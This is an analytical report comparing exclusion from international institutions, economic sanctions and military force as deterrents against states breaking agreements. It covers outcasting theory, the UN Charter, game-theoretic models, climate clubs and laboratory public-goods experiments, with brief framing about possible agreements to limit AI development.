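# Does the threat of expulsion deter states from breaking agreements better than the threat of force? Evidence from international institutions and its bearing on AI

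## What is being compared: exclusion, economic sanctions and force

No police force enforces international agreements, so when a state breaks one, the other parties must decide how to respond. Broadly, they have three choices. They can exclude the violator from the benefits that the agreement gives its members. They can cut trade, finance or aid that the agreement did not create. Or they can use or threaten force. Lawyers and political scientists have long argued over which of these makes governments keep their agreements. The question would also arise under any agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI), where a violator might hope for a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder no longer depends on the cooperation or restraint of others.

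This report is about defection, in which a member state deliberately breaks an agreement that benefits it. A state may also miss an obligation because it lacks money or competence, which is a different problem that threats do little to solve.

### Law without police

Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro make the fullest case for exclusion in *Outcasting* (2011). They argue that a legal system can enforce its rules without force, by "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership", which they call outcasting, and that people who are not its officials can carry this out. Sceptics had long held that international law is not really law because it has no officials to enforce it by force. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the sceptics wrongly treat the modern state as the only model of a legal system.

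Their example is medieval Iceland. From 930 until it submitted to Norway in 1262–64, the island had a national assembly with courts and a legislature, but no army, sheriffs or public prosecutors, so a victim had to bring the case himself. If he won, the court fined the offender three marks for a petty offence and outlawed him for a serious one. Lesser outlawry meant three years of banishment and the loss of property. Full outlawry meant exile for life, and anyone could kill a full outlaw without penalty. A man who did not pay his fine became a lesser outlaw, and a lesser outlaw who stayed in the country became a full one. Anyone who sheltered an outlaw risked outlawry too.

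Icelandic outlawry involved more violence than the theory of exclusion suggests. The man who had won the case was obliged to kill a full outlaw, and an outlaw could earn a reprieve by killing three others. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that killing was dangerous and few people were eager to do it, so exclusion was the main means of enforcement. That may be so, but exclusion was effective partly because hardly anyone could survive without neighbours in a poor country with a harsh climate. An Icelandic outlaw therefore had almost no outside option (what a party can still obtain from others after its exclusion), whereas most states have a better one.

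International organisations use the same method but without killing anyone. The World Health Organization can suspend the vote of a member that does not pay its dues. If the World Trade Organization (WTO) finds that a state has broken its rules, the injured state may withdraw trade concessions from the offender up to a fixed amount.

Hathaway and Shapiro sort such arrangements along several lines, two of which matter most for deterrence. One is whether the penalty is in kind. For example, members of the Universal Postal Union may stop carrying the mail of a state that obstructs theirs. Penalties in kind work when an agreement produces a club good, a benefit that members share and can deny to outsiders. They fail for a public good, such as a protected ozone layer, because nobody can keep the violator from enjoying it. They also fail for human rights, since no government can sensibly answer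 torture with torture. In these cases, states can link the agreement to some other benefit and threaten to withdraw that. The European Convention on Human Rights is backed by the threat of expulsion from the Council of Europe, which would put a violator's political and economic ties at risk, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts a violator's trade in the substances it controls.

The other distinction is whether the remaining members may exclude the violator (a permissive rule) or must do so (a mandatory rule). WTO retaliation is permissive. A mandatory rule is useful when exclusion also hurts the states imposing it, because each would prefer to leave the job to others. In 1992 the UN Security Council ordered all states to cut air links and arms sales to Libya, to press it to cooperate with investigations into the bombing of two airliners. Hathaway and Shapiro think that far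 fewer states would have joined if they had been free to choose, which is plausible, but they do not test it.

They also identify a limit to exclusion, which can do without force only where the excluders control the benefit. In a boycott, the excluders simply stop dealing with the target, so they don't need its cooperation. But when a port forbids a substandard tanker to sail, somebody has to seize the ship if the crew disobeys.

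### The instruments on one scale

The Charter of the United Nations contains all three instruments, which makes it a convenient ruler.

| Article | Measure | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Loss of the vote in the General Assembly | Arrears equal to two full years of contributions |
| 5 | Suspension of the rights of membership | The Security Council has already taken preventive or enforcement action against the member |
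| 6 | Expulsion | Persistent violation of the Charter's principles |
| 41 | Interruption of economic relations, transport and communications; severance of diplomatic relations | A threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression |
| 42 | Action by air, sea or land forces, including blockade | The Council considers that Article 41 measures would be, or have proved, inadequate |

Suspension removes some or all of a member's rights for a time, while expulsion ends its membership against its will. Article 5 of the Charter allows suspension only after the Council has acted against the member, so suspension accompanies coercion and is not a milder substitute for it. The only firm order of escalation in the text runs from economic measures to force, which does not quite support reading the table as a ladder with exclusion on the lower rungs.

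Both suspension and expulsion need a recommendation from the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto, and then a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. In October 1974 a draft resolution to expel South Africa won ten votes in the Council, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed it (Sievers and Daws, *Adding to the record a failed 1974 proposal to expel South Africa*, 2015). *United Nations & its Leadership Challenged by an Existential Crisis* (Global Issues, 2022) lists three cases in which the Assembly effectively excluded a state without formally expelling it: South Africa in 1974, Yugoslavia in 1992 and Cambodia in 1997.

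Most international organisations have no power to expel a member, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* (2022); the Council of Europe is an exception. Under the general law of treaties, if one party commits a serious breach, the others may unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty between themselves and that party. Mańko (2023), in *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations*, reports that some experts would extend this rule to expulsion from an organisation. Buscemi (2022), in *Outcasting the Aggressor*, grades forms of exclusion from the loss of certain participation rights, through the interruption of services and full suspension, up to expulsion.

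Exclusion is hard to separate from economic sanctions. Hathaway and Shapiro classify the Security Council's economic measures as outcasting because they cast a state out of existing economic relations. Yet in *Hathaway and Shapiro Respond Part II* (2011) they reassure defenders of national sovereignty that international law can take away only those benefits "that it has itself generated". The UN Charter did not generate the Libyan air traffic or arms imports that the Council restricted. If a general embargo counts as exclusion, its successes and failures count as exclusion's too, and the effects of exclusion can no longer be compared with those of economic sanctions.

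The source of the withdrawn benefit distinguishes exclusion from economic sanctions. Exclusion withdraws a benefit that a regime reserves for members in good standing. An economic sanction cuts trade, finance or aid beyond what the broken agreement created. By this rule, WTO retaliation and expulsion from the Council of Europe are exclusion. So are the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, because the treaty makes that trade a privilege of membership. The measures against Libya were economic sanctions. Hathaway and Shapiro use "outcasting" only for the punishment of rule-breakers, whereas exclusion also includes refusal of entry and trade bans on states that never joined.

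Military sanctions are easier to recognise. They are the use or threat of force to punish or stop a violation, whether by an institution or by states acting alone.

### Does exclusion only work on the weak?

The veto is the clearest sign of a wider problem. The more a state contributes to the shared benefits, the more the other members lose by excluding it, and the more willing they are to overlook its violations. Hathaway and Shapiro raise this objection to their own argument, using the example of Antigua, which won a WTO case against the United States over internet gambling. The arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year, but by 2011 it had not done so. The sum was a small fraction of what Antigua had asked for, and the United States supplied 58.2 percent of its imports.

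Critics objected more strongly in an exchange on the law blog Opinio Juris. In *Gary Bass Responds to Hathaway and Shapiro on Outcasting*, Bass (2011) asked about China, which is deeply embedded in the world economy but too powerful for others to cast out easily. James Gathii added in *Outcasting as Inclusion and Exclusion* that the line between insiders and outcasts has depended on culture as well as power, and that European jurists once drew it in a way that justified colonisation.

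Hathaway and Shapiro concede the point about China in *Hathaway and Shapiro Respond* (2011). They add that China also gives other states an outside option, since it did business with North Korea, Myanmar, Sudan and Zimbabwe while much of the world was trying to isolate them. They reply to Gathii that exclusion out of prejudice is not outcasting. They also note that inequality among states is older than outcasting, and that shared regimes can bind strong and weak states together and benefit both. *Hathaway and Shapiro Closing Post* (2011) takes up their argument that outcasting will probably grow stronger as states rely on one another more.

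Inequality between states is old, but that does not tell us whether the threat of exclusion would stop a great power. Growing interdependence makes exclusion harder on the excluded state, but also on the states that exclude it, because they come to need it too. Bass remarks in passing that any form of sanction works less well against strong states than against weak ones. Using force against a major power is also dangerous and expensive. The objection should therefore lower expectations of exclusion in such cases, but it does not show that a military threat would do better. Powerful states can also be excluded. Buscemi records that in 2022, for the first time since the founding of the UN, a large number of organisations denied membership benefits to a permanent member of the Security Council, Russia.

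### Deterrence and compellence

Keeping a state from breaking an agreement is a different task from making it stop once it has started. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling reserved "deterrence" for threats meant to prevent an action and coined "compellence" for threats meant to produce an action or reverse one already under way.

The Western garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War was a deterrent. It was clear what the garrison was there to resist, and it only had to stay where it was. Schelling's best example of compellence dates from June 1945, when French troops under de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies,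 and they withdrew. Truman succeeded without trying to dislodge the troops, by withholding supplies from an ally, which is closer to exclusion than to force.

A deterrent threat can remain in place indefinitely, and the side making it gives up little if it works. A compellent threat needs a deadline. The side making it must be able to sustain the pressure for as long as necessary, and to stop when the other side gives way, because otherwise the other side has no reason to do so. An expulsion clause in a treaty is a deterrent as long as every member complies. Once an organisation suspends a member, it is trying to compel that member to comply, and can offer to restore membership in return. An expelled state has less to gain from yielding unless readmission is a real prospect.

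Compellence also has to work within the response window, the time between the discovery of a violation and the point when other states can no longer respond to it. Slow forms of pressure therefore need a long window. Schelling observes that cutting off supplies does little on the first day and not much more on the second.

### Why successful threats leave few traces

Broken agreements leave a record, but a government that decides against a violation because of the penalty seldom tells anyone. Most of the available data therefore concern attempts to reverse violations rather than deter them. An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 100 states are tempted to break each of two agreements, one backed by a severe penalty and the other by a mild one.

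| | Severe penalty | Mild penalty |
|---|---|---|
| States tempted to violate | 100 | 100 |
| States that hold back because of the threat | 90 | 20 |
| States that violate and suffer the penalty | 10 | 80 |
| Violators that then give way | 0 | 24 |
| Success rate of the penalty once imposed | 0% | 30% |
| Violations that remain | 10 | 56 |

In the table, the severe penalty deters nine violations in ten but fails every time it is imposed, because the ten states that defied it were the ones that cared least about it or wanted the prize most. A historian who saw only the imposed penalties would recommend the mild one, which would lead to more than five times as many violations. Statisticians call this a selection effect. The observable cases are not typical because the threat itself affected which cases occurred. Correcting for this is harder than the table suggests, since real data lack its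 first row, the number of states tempted to violate. Many states that comply were never tempted, and counting them all as deterred would overstate the effect of any penalty.

Researchers who study sanctions have had to deal with this problem. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has every incentive to concede early, so most successes should occur when sanctions are threatened but never imposed. Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, models the imposition and success of sanctions together and finds that the two processes are linked; a study of only imposed sanctions uses a censored sample.

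Military threats raise the same difficulty. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, separates general deterrence, which prevents a challenge from arising, from immediate deterrence, which begins once a state has made its challenge. A state that challenges a defender it expects to fight must care a great deal about the outcome. Within a crisis, the most credible threats therefore tend to meet the most determined opponents and to fail more often than less credible ones. Fearon uses this to explain why one pair of scholars counted 34 successes in 58 crises, while another pair, working from much the same history, accepted only ten cases and at most two successes. The second pair had dropped cases where the threats were not credible, which on Fearon's account should raise the failure rate. Their one robust success was in 1964, when the United States kept Turkey from invading Cyprus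 by threatening to suspend economic aid.

Governments also distort the comparison by keeping harsh measures for hard cases. Exclusion and force would be equally effective if each settled 60 percent of easy disputes and 20 percent of hard ones. But if governments used exclusion in 80 easy disputes and 20 hard ones, it would succeed 52 times in 100, and if they used force in 10 easy disputes and 90 hard ones, it would succeed 24 times in 100. Exclusion would then look about twice as effective as force, only because of the choice of cases. Article 42 of the Charter builds this bias into law by reserving force for situations in which the Council has judged economic measures inadequate.

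## Theory: when losing membership costs more than the threat of force

Successful threats leave few traces, so it helps to work out in theory how a threat should affect a government that is still deciding whether to cheat. Game theorists treat an agreement as a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice year after year, so a state that cheats today risks its later benefits.

### Comparing the two threats

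Suppose that a member can break the agreement once and gain *g*. The other members detect the breach with probability *p*. If they detect it, the chance that they really exclude the violator is *e*. Exclusion then costs the violator *V*, which is the present value of everything that membership would have brought it in later years, over and above its outside option. A government that weighs only expected gains and losses will comply if

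*g* < *p* × *e* × *V*

Force works the same way. If the others respond to a detected breach by attacking with probability *q*, and an attack does harm *H*, the government will comply if

*g* < *p* × *q* × *H*

As a hypothetical example, suppose membership is worth 4 a year more than the outside option and the discount factor is 0.9, so a benefit due next year counts for nine tenths of the same benefit today. The lost benefits start next year, so *V* is 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.81 + ..., or 36. If *p* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.5, the expected loss from exclusion is 0.8 × 0.5 × 36, or 14.4. Suppose an attack would do harm of 100, nearly three times as much as exclusion, but its probability, which replaces *e*, is only 0.1. The expected loss from force is then 0.8 × 0.1 × 100, or 8. The threat of exclusion would deter a government that stood to gain 10 by cheating, but the threat of force would not. If the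 government stood to gain 20, neither threat would be enough alone, but the two together would deter it because the expected losses add up to 22.4.

The chance of detection appears in both conditions, so better monitoring strengthens both threats without changing which is stronger. Exclusion is the stronger deterrent whenever *e* × *V* is larger than *q* × *H*. In this example, the two are equal when the chance of attack is 0.18. The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps *p* at 0.8 and *H* at 100.

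| Assumption changed | *V* | Expected loss from exclusion | Chance of attack at which force deters equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 14.4 | 18% |
| A rival bloc replaces three quarters of the benefit | 9 | 3.6 | 4.5% |
| Members exclude with a chance of 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 36 | 2.9 | 3.6% |
| The government is impatient (discount factor 0.7) | 9.3 | 3.7 | 4.7% |
| The violator goes on enjoying the benefit | 0 | 0 | 0% |

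The threat of exclusion fails more easily than the threat of force. It loses most of its effect when a state has a good alternative to membership. The same happens when a leader has a short time horizon, because the losses from exclusion build up over decades, while the damage from an attack is immediate. A leader who faces an election or a coup next year may care little about the benefits of membership ten years from now. The threat is weaker still when breaking the agreement could bring a decisive gain, because a prize that freed the winner from needing the other members would both raise *g* and lower *V*.

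None of this makes force the better deterrent in practice. War harms the attacker too, so *q* is lower when the target can hit back harder. Both *e* and *q* depend on what other governments decide, which a would-be violator has to guess. Most theoretical work on exclusion is about that decision.

### What members can withhold

*V* is above zero only if the members control a club good. A climate agreement is the standard example of an agreement that lacks one. As *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* points out, nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of lower emissions, so other penalties or rewards have to make participation worthwhile.

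Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculated how little countries would do without such clubs. In his simplest model, a government that considers only its own citizens sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide multiplied by its country's share of world output. With ten countries of equal size, each would charge a tenth of the efficient price. With the actual sizes of the world's economies, the average is about 12 percent of the efficient price. Countries can do better by forming a coalition, but in this model only coalitions of two or three are stable. As more countries join, the group's best price rises further above what any member would choose alone, so a country that leaves saves a lot of money and still benefits from the others' cuts.

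The remaining members could threaten to pollute more if anyone leaves, but this would punish them as well as the leaver. Nordhaus compares such threats to a doomsday device. He proposes linking the agreement to trade, which members can restrict.

For expulsion to deter, the club good must also survive the violation. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, assume that a player would rather be in the group than out of it even if every member cheats. This assumption fails if one breach would ruin whatever the agreement provides, because the violator then loses nothing further by being shut out.

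### Why members hesitate to expel

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen open with a parable about a man who stays at home while the rest of his tribe hunts together. When the others complain, he replies that they should "let bygones be bygones", because they will all eat better tomorrow if he joins the hunt than if they drive him out. Once the harm is done, expelling a useful member only adds to the group's losses, so if everyone can see this in advance, nobody has reason to fear expulsion.

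In the story the tribe expels him at once, and Hirshleifer and Rasmusen set out to show how this could be rational. In each round of their game, the members first vote on expulsions, and one vote is enough to expel a player for that round. Those who remain then decide whether to contribute to a joint product, and each receives more when more of them contribute.

The argument starts with the final round and works backwards. Nobody contributes in the final round because no punishment can follow. The size of the group no longer matters then, so members lose nothing by expelling someone. They can therefore credibly threaten to expel anyone who cheats in the second-to-last round, which keeps players contributing in that round. In earlier rounds, the group does lose something by expelling a contributor. Members still do it because anyone who fails to vote against a cheat becomes the next target.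 Each member would get only a share of the group's gain from sparing the cheat, but would be punished individually for sparing him. The result holds if players are patient enough and lose more from expulsion than they save by not contributing.

In the final round, members neither gain nor lose by expelling a cheat, so even a small loss from doing so would stop them, and cooperation in the earlier rounds would then collapse too. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen solve this by giving players a slight taste for punishing wrongdoers, which they call "a little morality". Without it, the game has a second equilibrium in which everybody cheats and nobody expels anyone. Ostracism can also enforce bad rules as easily as good ones. In one example with six players, the fear of expulsion keeps them all following a custom that gives each a payoff of 125, when each could have had 200 if they had dropped it.

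This may carry over only partly to states. Medieval Iceland had the crucial rule that anyone who sheltered an outlaw risked being outlawed too. The UN Charter has no equivalent, so a government can vote against an expulsion without penalty. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen think their result would hold even if expulsion required the agreement of every member except the accused, but that does not help when the accused state can veto its own expulsion.

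Their players are also identical, whereas real clubs lose more by expelling a large contributor than a small one. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives an example from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that capped the emissions of industrialised countries and let them trade emission permits. Its compliance rules allowed the parties to suspend a violator from this trade. But suspending a large seller would raise the price of permits and hurt every country that needed to buy them, while suspending a large buyer would lower the price and hurt the sellers. Either way, some compliant countries would gain and others would lose, so the punishment could divide them. A large member can foresee this and will estimate its own *e* to be well below a small member's.

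### Victims who keep quiet

In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe, everyone can see who missed the hunt. But often only the victim of a breach knows about it, so exclusion depends on the victim telling the others. In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) asked whether the victim would want to tell them.

Their example has three players, Ann, Bob and Carol. Pairs meet at random, at an average rate λ, and each partner decides how much effort to make for the other. Nobody outside the pair sees what happens. More effort benefits both but makes shirking more tempting. If each pair relies only on its own threats, so that only Bob punishes Ann for cheating him, the most effort they can sustain is λ/*r*, where *r* is the rate at which they discount the future. If a machine reported every breach to everyone, a cheat would lose both partners at once, and the players could sustain twice as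 much effort.

Without the machine, Bob has to decide whether to tell Carol that Ann has cheated him. If he does, they both shun Ann for good. Ann can then no longer punish Bob, so cooperation between Bob and Carol falls back to λ/*r*. If he says nothing, Carol will go on making the higher effort and Bob can cheat her, so he does better by keeping quiet. Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism, the harshest penalty, therefore supports no more cooperation than each pair could sustain alone.

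Temporary ostracism can do better than permanent ostracism. If Ann will eventually return, Bob can look forward to working with her again, but if he cheats Carol, he will have to wait until he is forgiven himself. Ali and Miller show that temporary ostracism does better in a community of *n* players if *r* < 2λ(*n* − 3), that is, if the community is large enough or its members are patient enough. In their construction, players return at separate, random times, and the advantage would disappear if everyone were forgiven at once.

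The result depends on breaches being private. If a public record lists every meeting and the players can prove what happened there, silence becomes suspicious and permanent ostracism works again. A treaty whose inspectors report to all members is therefore in a better position than one that relies on complaints, or on governments that learn of breaches through secret intelligence and may have reasons not to share it.

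Forgiveness also reduces what a violator loses. In the earlier example, the violator would lose 23.4 from a ten-year suspension and 14.7 from a five-year one, compared with 36 from permanent expulsion. To deter as well as permanent expulsion does when *p* × *e* is 0.4, a ten-year suspension would need *p* × *e* to be 0.61. A five-year suspension would need 0.98, so members would have to be almost certain to both detect the breach and act on it. Shorter penalties therefore deter better only if they make reporting and enforcement much more likely. In both models, forgiveness comes after the punishment, and a member who expects forgiveness instead of punishment has no reason to comply.

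### Nordhaus's climate club

With his climate club, Nordhaus tries to find a penalty that members would be glad to impose. Members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach through a tax, tradable permits or both. They also put a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join.

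A country with some market power can gain from a small tariff, since foreign sellers absorb part of it by lowering their prices. In Nordhaus's model, an extra American tariff of 1 percent on Chinese goods raises US national income by 0.1 percent and lowers China's by 0.018 percent. Punishing outsiders therefore benefits members, so *e* should be close to 1. Nordhaus contrasts this with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which would raise energy prices in Europe as well.

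He tested the idea on a model of the world economy with 15 regions. He combined four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent, and for each of the 44 combinations looked for a coalition that no group of countries would want to leave or join.

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions in the club, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| All four prices | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
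| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing membership |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

With a price of $25 and all other rich countries in the club, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off joining if the tariff were 4 percent. Much of the difference comes from the tariffs that the United States, as a member, would collect from the remaining outsiders. Nordhaus also ran the model with the original Kyoto members and no penalties, and the coalition collapsed every time.

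The club works much less well at a target of $100. A large country has to raise its carbon price from the $2.50 it would charge on its own to $25 in a club with a modest target, but from $10 to $100 in an ambitious one, and the cost of cutting emissions climbs steeply. So *g* grows, while the penalty from a given tariff stays the same. Most countries then prefer to pay the tariff, and because so few have joined, it covers little of their trade and does them little harm. At moderate tariff rates, the world's average carbon price is lower with a target of $100 than with a target of $50.

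Whether a general tariff counts as exclusion is debatable. Countries gained access to each other's markets through trade agreements, not the climate club, so under the rule adopted in the previous section the tariff is closer to an economic sanction. The model is good evidence that an agreement about a public good needs a penalty from outside the agreement, but weaker evidence about expulsion from a club that provides valuable benefits of its own.

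### Would members impose the tariffs?

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. He would have governments amend international trade law to permit the penalty tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, do not think this is viable, because the only two amendments that WTO members have passed took about twenty years to become law. They propose a club that would rely on existing exceptions in trade law, with a surcharge of up to 10 percent on most imports from outsiders and higher tariffs on carbon-intensive goods. But they concede that its success may depend on the United States joining, or at least not retaliating.

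Retaliation matters because it makes a profitable penalty expensive for the countries imposing it. Iverson (2024) notes in *Tiered Climate Clubs* that a small club is most exposed to retaliation because it has little trade to threaten anyone with. He also cites earlier modelling which suggested that the United States may be "too big to punish". Iverson proposes asking less of outsiders. If the United States and the European Union formed an ordinary club of two, worldwide emission cuts would rise only from 7 to 9 percent of the efficient level. If they instead demanded that other countries charge 43 percent of the club's own carbon price, which is low enough not to provoke a trade war in his model, cuts would reach 32 percent, or 16 percent if the two leaders cannot discipline each other. A larger core would have more leverage, and Iverson reports a result by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour that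 a club led by the United States, the European Union and China could reach 68 percent.

Other models are less encouraging about the threat. Eichner and Pethig (2015) studied a total embargo on countries that refuse to join and found that it could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending on how much countries differ. In some cases an embargo would have held a worldwide agreement together, but the threat was not credible because members would not have wanted to carry it out. Payments among members could sometimes make it credible. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2018) uses Nordhaus's numbers and finds that linking climate to trade may produce full cooperation on both, partial cooperation on both, or no improvement.

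Before Nordhaus published his model, Barrett had pointed out that a trade penalty must be severe to change behaviour, but that penalties usually become less credible as they become more severe. A harsh penalty attached to an agreement that others consider unfair may also look illegitimate and start a trade war. Barrett's example of a credible penalty comes from the steel dispute of 2002–03. The United States had imposed tariffs on imported steel and kept them after losing the case at the WTO. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. This was compellence, since the violation had already happened, and it required a penalty that the European Union was able and willing to impose by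 itself.

Kyoto's main penalty was the opposite. A country that exceeded its cap by 100 tons had to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. But it had to impose this penalty on itself, and it could first demand a looser cap as a condition of signing up again, or fail to comply again and carry the extra cuts forward. A country considering a violation could reasonably treat *e* as zero. In *How to enforce climate agreements with trade measures*, Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz (2024) still favour trade penalties, but in separate agreements for individual sectors, where obligations would determine access to trade.

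### Management or enforcement

All these models assume that governments cheat because they gain from it. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes rejected that assumption in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the best-known statement of the managerial view. They argued that states usually mean to keep their agreements, and that most breaches come from ambiguous wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. In their view, penalties are expensive to impose and don't address these causes. They recommended that treaty bodies instead clarify the rules, collect reports, settle disputes and help governments that are struggling to comply.

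Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted that compliance is generally good and that states have achieved it with little enforcement. They objected to the conclusion drawn from this, because governments choose which treaties to sign. If a treaty requires little more than its members would have done anyway, they will comply whether or not anyone threatens them. They called an agreement deep if it moves states a long way from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a member can gain by cheating, and the larger the penalty needed to deter it.

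Nordhaus's simulations fit this argument closely. A 2 percent tariff is enough for a carbon price of $25, but at $100 even a 10 percent tariff does not bring in every region. The climate treaties fit it too. Nearly every country has joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and Barrett describes compliance with it as perfect, but it does not oblige anyone to reduce emissions. Kyoto required Canada to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level. In 2005 they were about 30 percent above that target. Canada had the capacity to comply and the target was clearly worded, but the government that ratified the treaty never adopted the policies needed to meet the target.

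The managerial view still explains breaches that come from incapacity. The Montreal Protocol combined a trade ban with payments to poorer countries for the cost of complying. Downs and his colleagues' argument is also hard to test, because a treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe. But incapacity and ambiguity are poor explanations for a breach when an agreement requires powerful states to give up something they badly want and could easily take.

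Stronger enforcement does not always deepen cooperation. Barrett warns that governments facing real penalties may press for weaker obligations to avoid incurring them. After the United States rejected Kyoto, Canada and Japan obtained generous credit for the carbon absorbed by their forests and land as a condition of ratifying. This kept them in the treaty but reduced the emissions cuts they had to make.

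## Laboratory experiments on expulsion and punishment

Whether a threat deters people depends on what they expect others to do, and we can't work that out from game theory alone. Economists have therefore tested penalties on paid volunteers, mostly students. They can run the same game with and without a threat and observe every player, which avoids the selection effect in the historical record.

### One round in numbers

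Most of these experiments use the public goods game. In the version in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), four players each receive 20 tokens and simultaneously decide how many to contribute to a common project. Each contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who contributed nothing. The contributor therefore gets back only 0.4 tokens, while the group gets 1.6 in total.

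If all four players contribute their 20 tokens, the project holds 80 and each player earns 32. If one player keeps his tokens, the project holds 60 and pays each player 24, so he ends up with 44 and the others with 24. If all four keep their tokens for the same reason, each ends up with 20.

In ten of the twenty rounds, players could fine one another after seeing what each had contributed. Each penalty point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round and cost the player who imposed it one token. If the three contributors each impose one point on the free rider, his earnings fall from 44 tokens to 30.8, slightly less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing, and theirs fall from 24 to 23. The contributors gain nothing from the fines in that round, so people who cared only about money would not impose them in the last round, or on strangers they would never meet again.

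### Fines

In practice, players fined free riders readily, even among strangers. Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play, some in groups that stayed together and others in groups that changed every round. In the fixed groups, the average contribution was 7.5 tokens without fines and 17.0 with them. In the changing groups, it was 3.7 without fines and 11.5 with them.

Some of this was deterrence. When players who had begun without fines learned that fines were now possible, their contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had imposed one. People often contribute more when a game restarts, but all six fixed groups that played in this order also gave more than they had in their first round without fines. Fines also worked as compellence. In the fixed groups, players fined for holding tokens back raised their contribution in the next round in 89 percent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average.

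Making the threat credible was expensive. In the first round with fines, groups earned about 40 percent less than groups without them. The fixed groups earned more than groups without fines from the fourth round on, and the changing groups only from the ninth.

### Expulsion by vote

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, replaced the fine with a vote to expel. They put 128 students at Brown University into groups of 16 for games of 15 rounds. Members could vote after every round except the last, and half the votes were enough to expel someone. Expelled players spent the remaining rounds in a second group, where everyone received half the usual income. Each member who voted for a successful expulsion paid a small fee, so a purely selfish player would never have voted for one.

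In the first round, players without a vote to expel members contributed 67 percent of their income, while newcomers to the game who had the vote contributed 87 percent. Nobody had been expelled yet, so the threat alone accounts for the difference. By round 12, groups that could expel members were contributing between 90 and 100 percent, and groups that could not were contributing less than 20 percent. Without the vote, contributions in the last round were 8 percent.

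Groups rarely had to carry out the threat of expulsion. Those that had first played without the vote expelled 4.5 of their 16 members on average, and those that had the vote from the start expelled 2.25. When the groups that had started with the vote played a second time, they expelled only 1.25. Votes from less than half the group served as a warning, and players who received them usually gave more in the next round.

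*Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005) reports a similar experiment in Bonn, with smaller groups and no second group for expelled members. The table shows the incentives in the two experiments, calculated from their payoff rules.

| | Cinyabuguma and colleagues | Maier-Rigaud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the start | 16 | 6 |
| Rounds | 15 | 10 |
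| Earnings per round if all contribute everything | 32 | 36 |
| Earnings of a single free rider | 40 | 40 |
| Earnings per round after expulsion | About 5 | 10 |
| Loss to each remaining member, per round, from expelling a full contributor | 2 | 6 |
| Share of players expelled | 8 to 28% | 34% |

Expulsion cost a cooperative member about the same in both experiments, 27 a round at Brown and 26 in Bonn, although expelled players had another group to join in only one of them. The main difference was that expelling a full contributor cost each remaining member three times as much in Bonn. Groups there still expelled 33 of 96 players, nine of them after the first round. The members who remained contributed more than 80 percent of their income, but this overstates the effect of expulsion, since an average rises automatically when the lowest contributors leave. If the expelled players are counted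 as contributing nothing, the average was about 70 percent, still well above the level without expulsion.

The threat alone had less effect in the Bonn experiment. In the journal version of the study, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2010) report that ostracism raised contributions significantly except in the first and last rounds. Players apparently had to see an expulsion before they took the threat seriously. They may have doubted that such small groups would give up a sixth of their potential contributions by expelling someone, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure that this explains the weaker effect.

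In both experiments, cooperation broke down at the end. At Brown, contributions fell sharply in round 15, after which there was no vote. In Bonn, players could still vote in the last round, but there were no more rounds to exclude anyone from. But Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups contributed 18.2 of their 20 tokens in the last round, because players could still be fined for what they did in it. This is the clearest laboratory evidence for the theoretical point that exclusion deters only people who expect to need the group later. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that the threat of expulsion also kept members from learning to trust each other, since contributions fall much less at the end of experiments in which players can talk.

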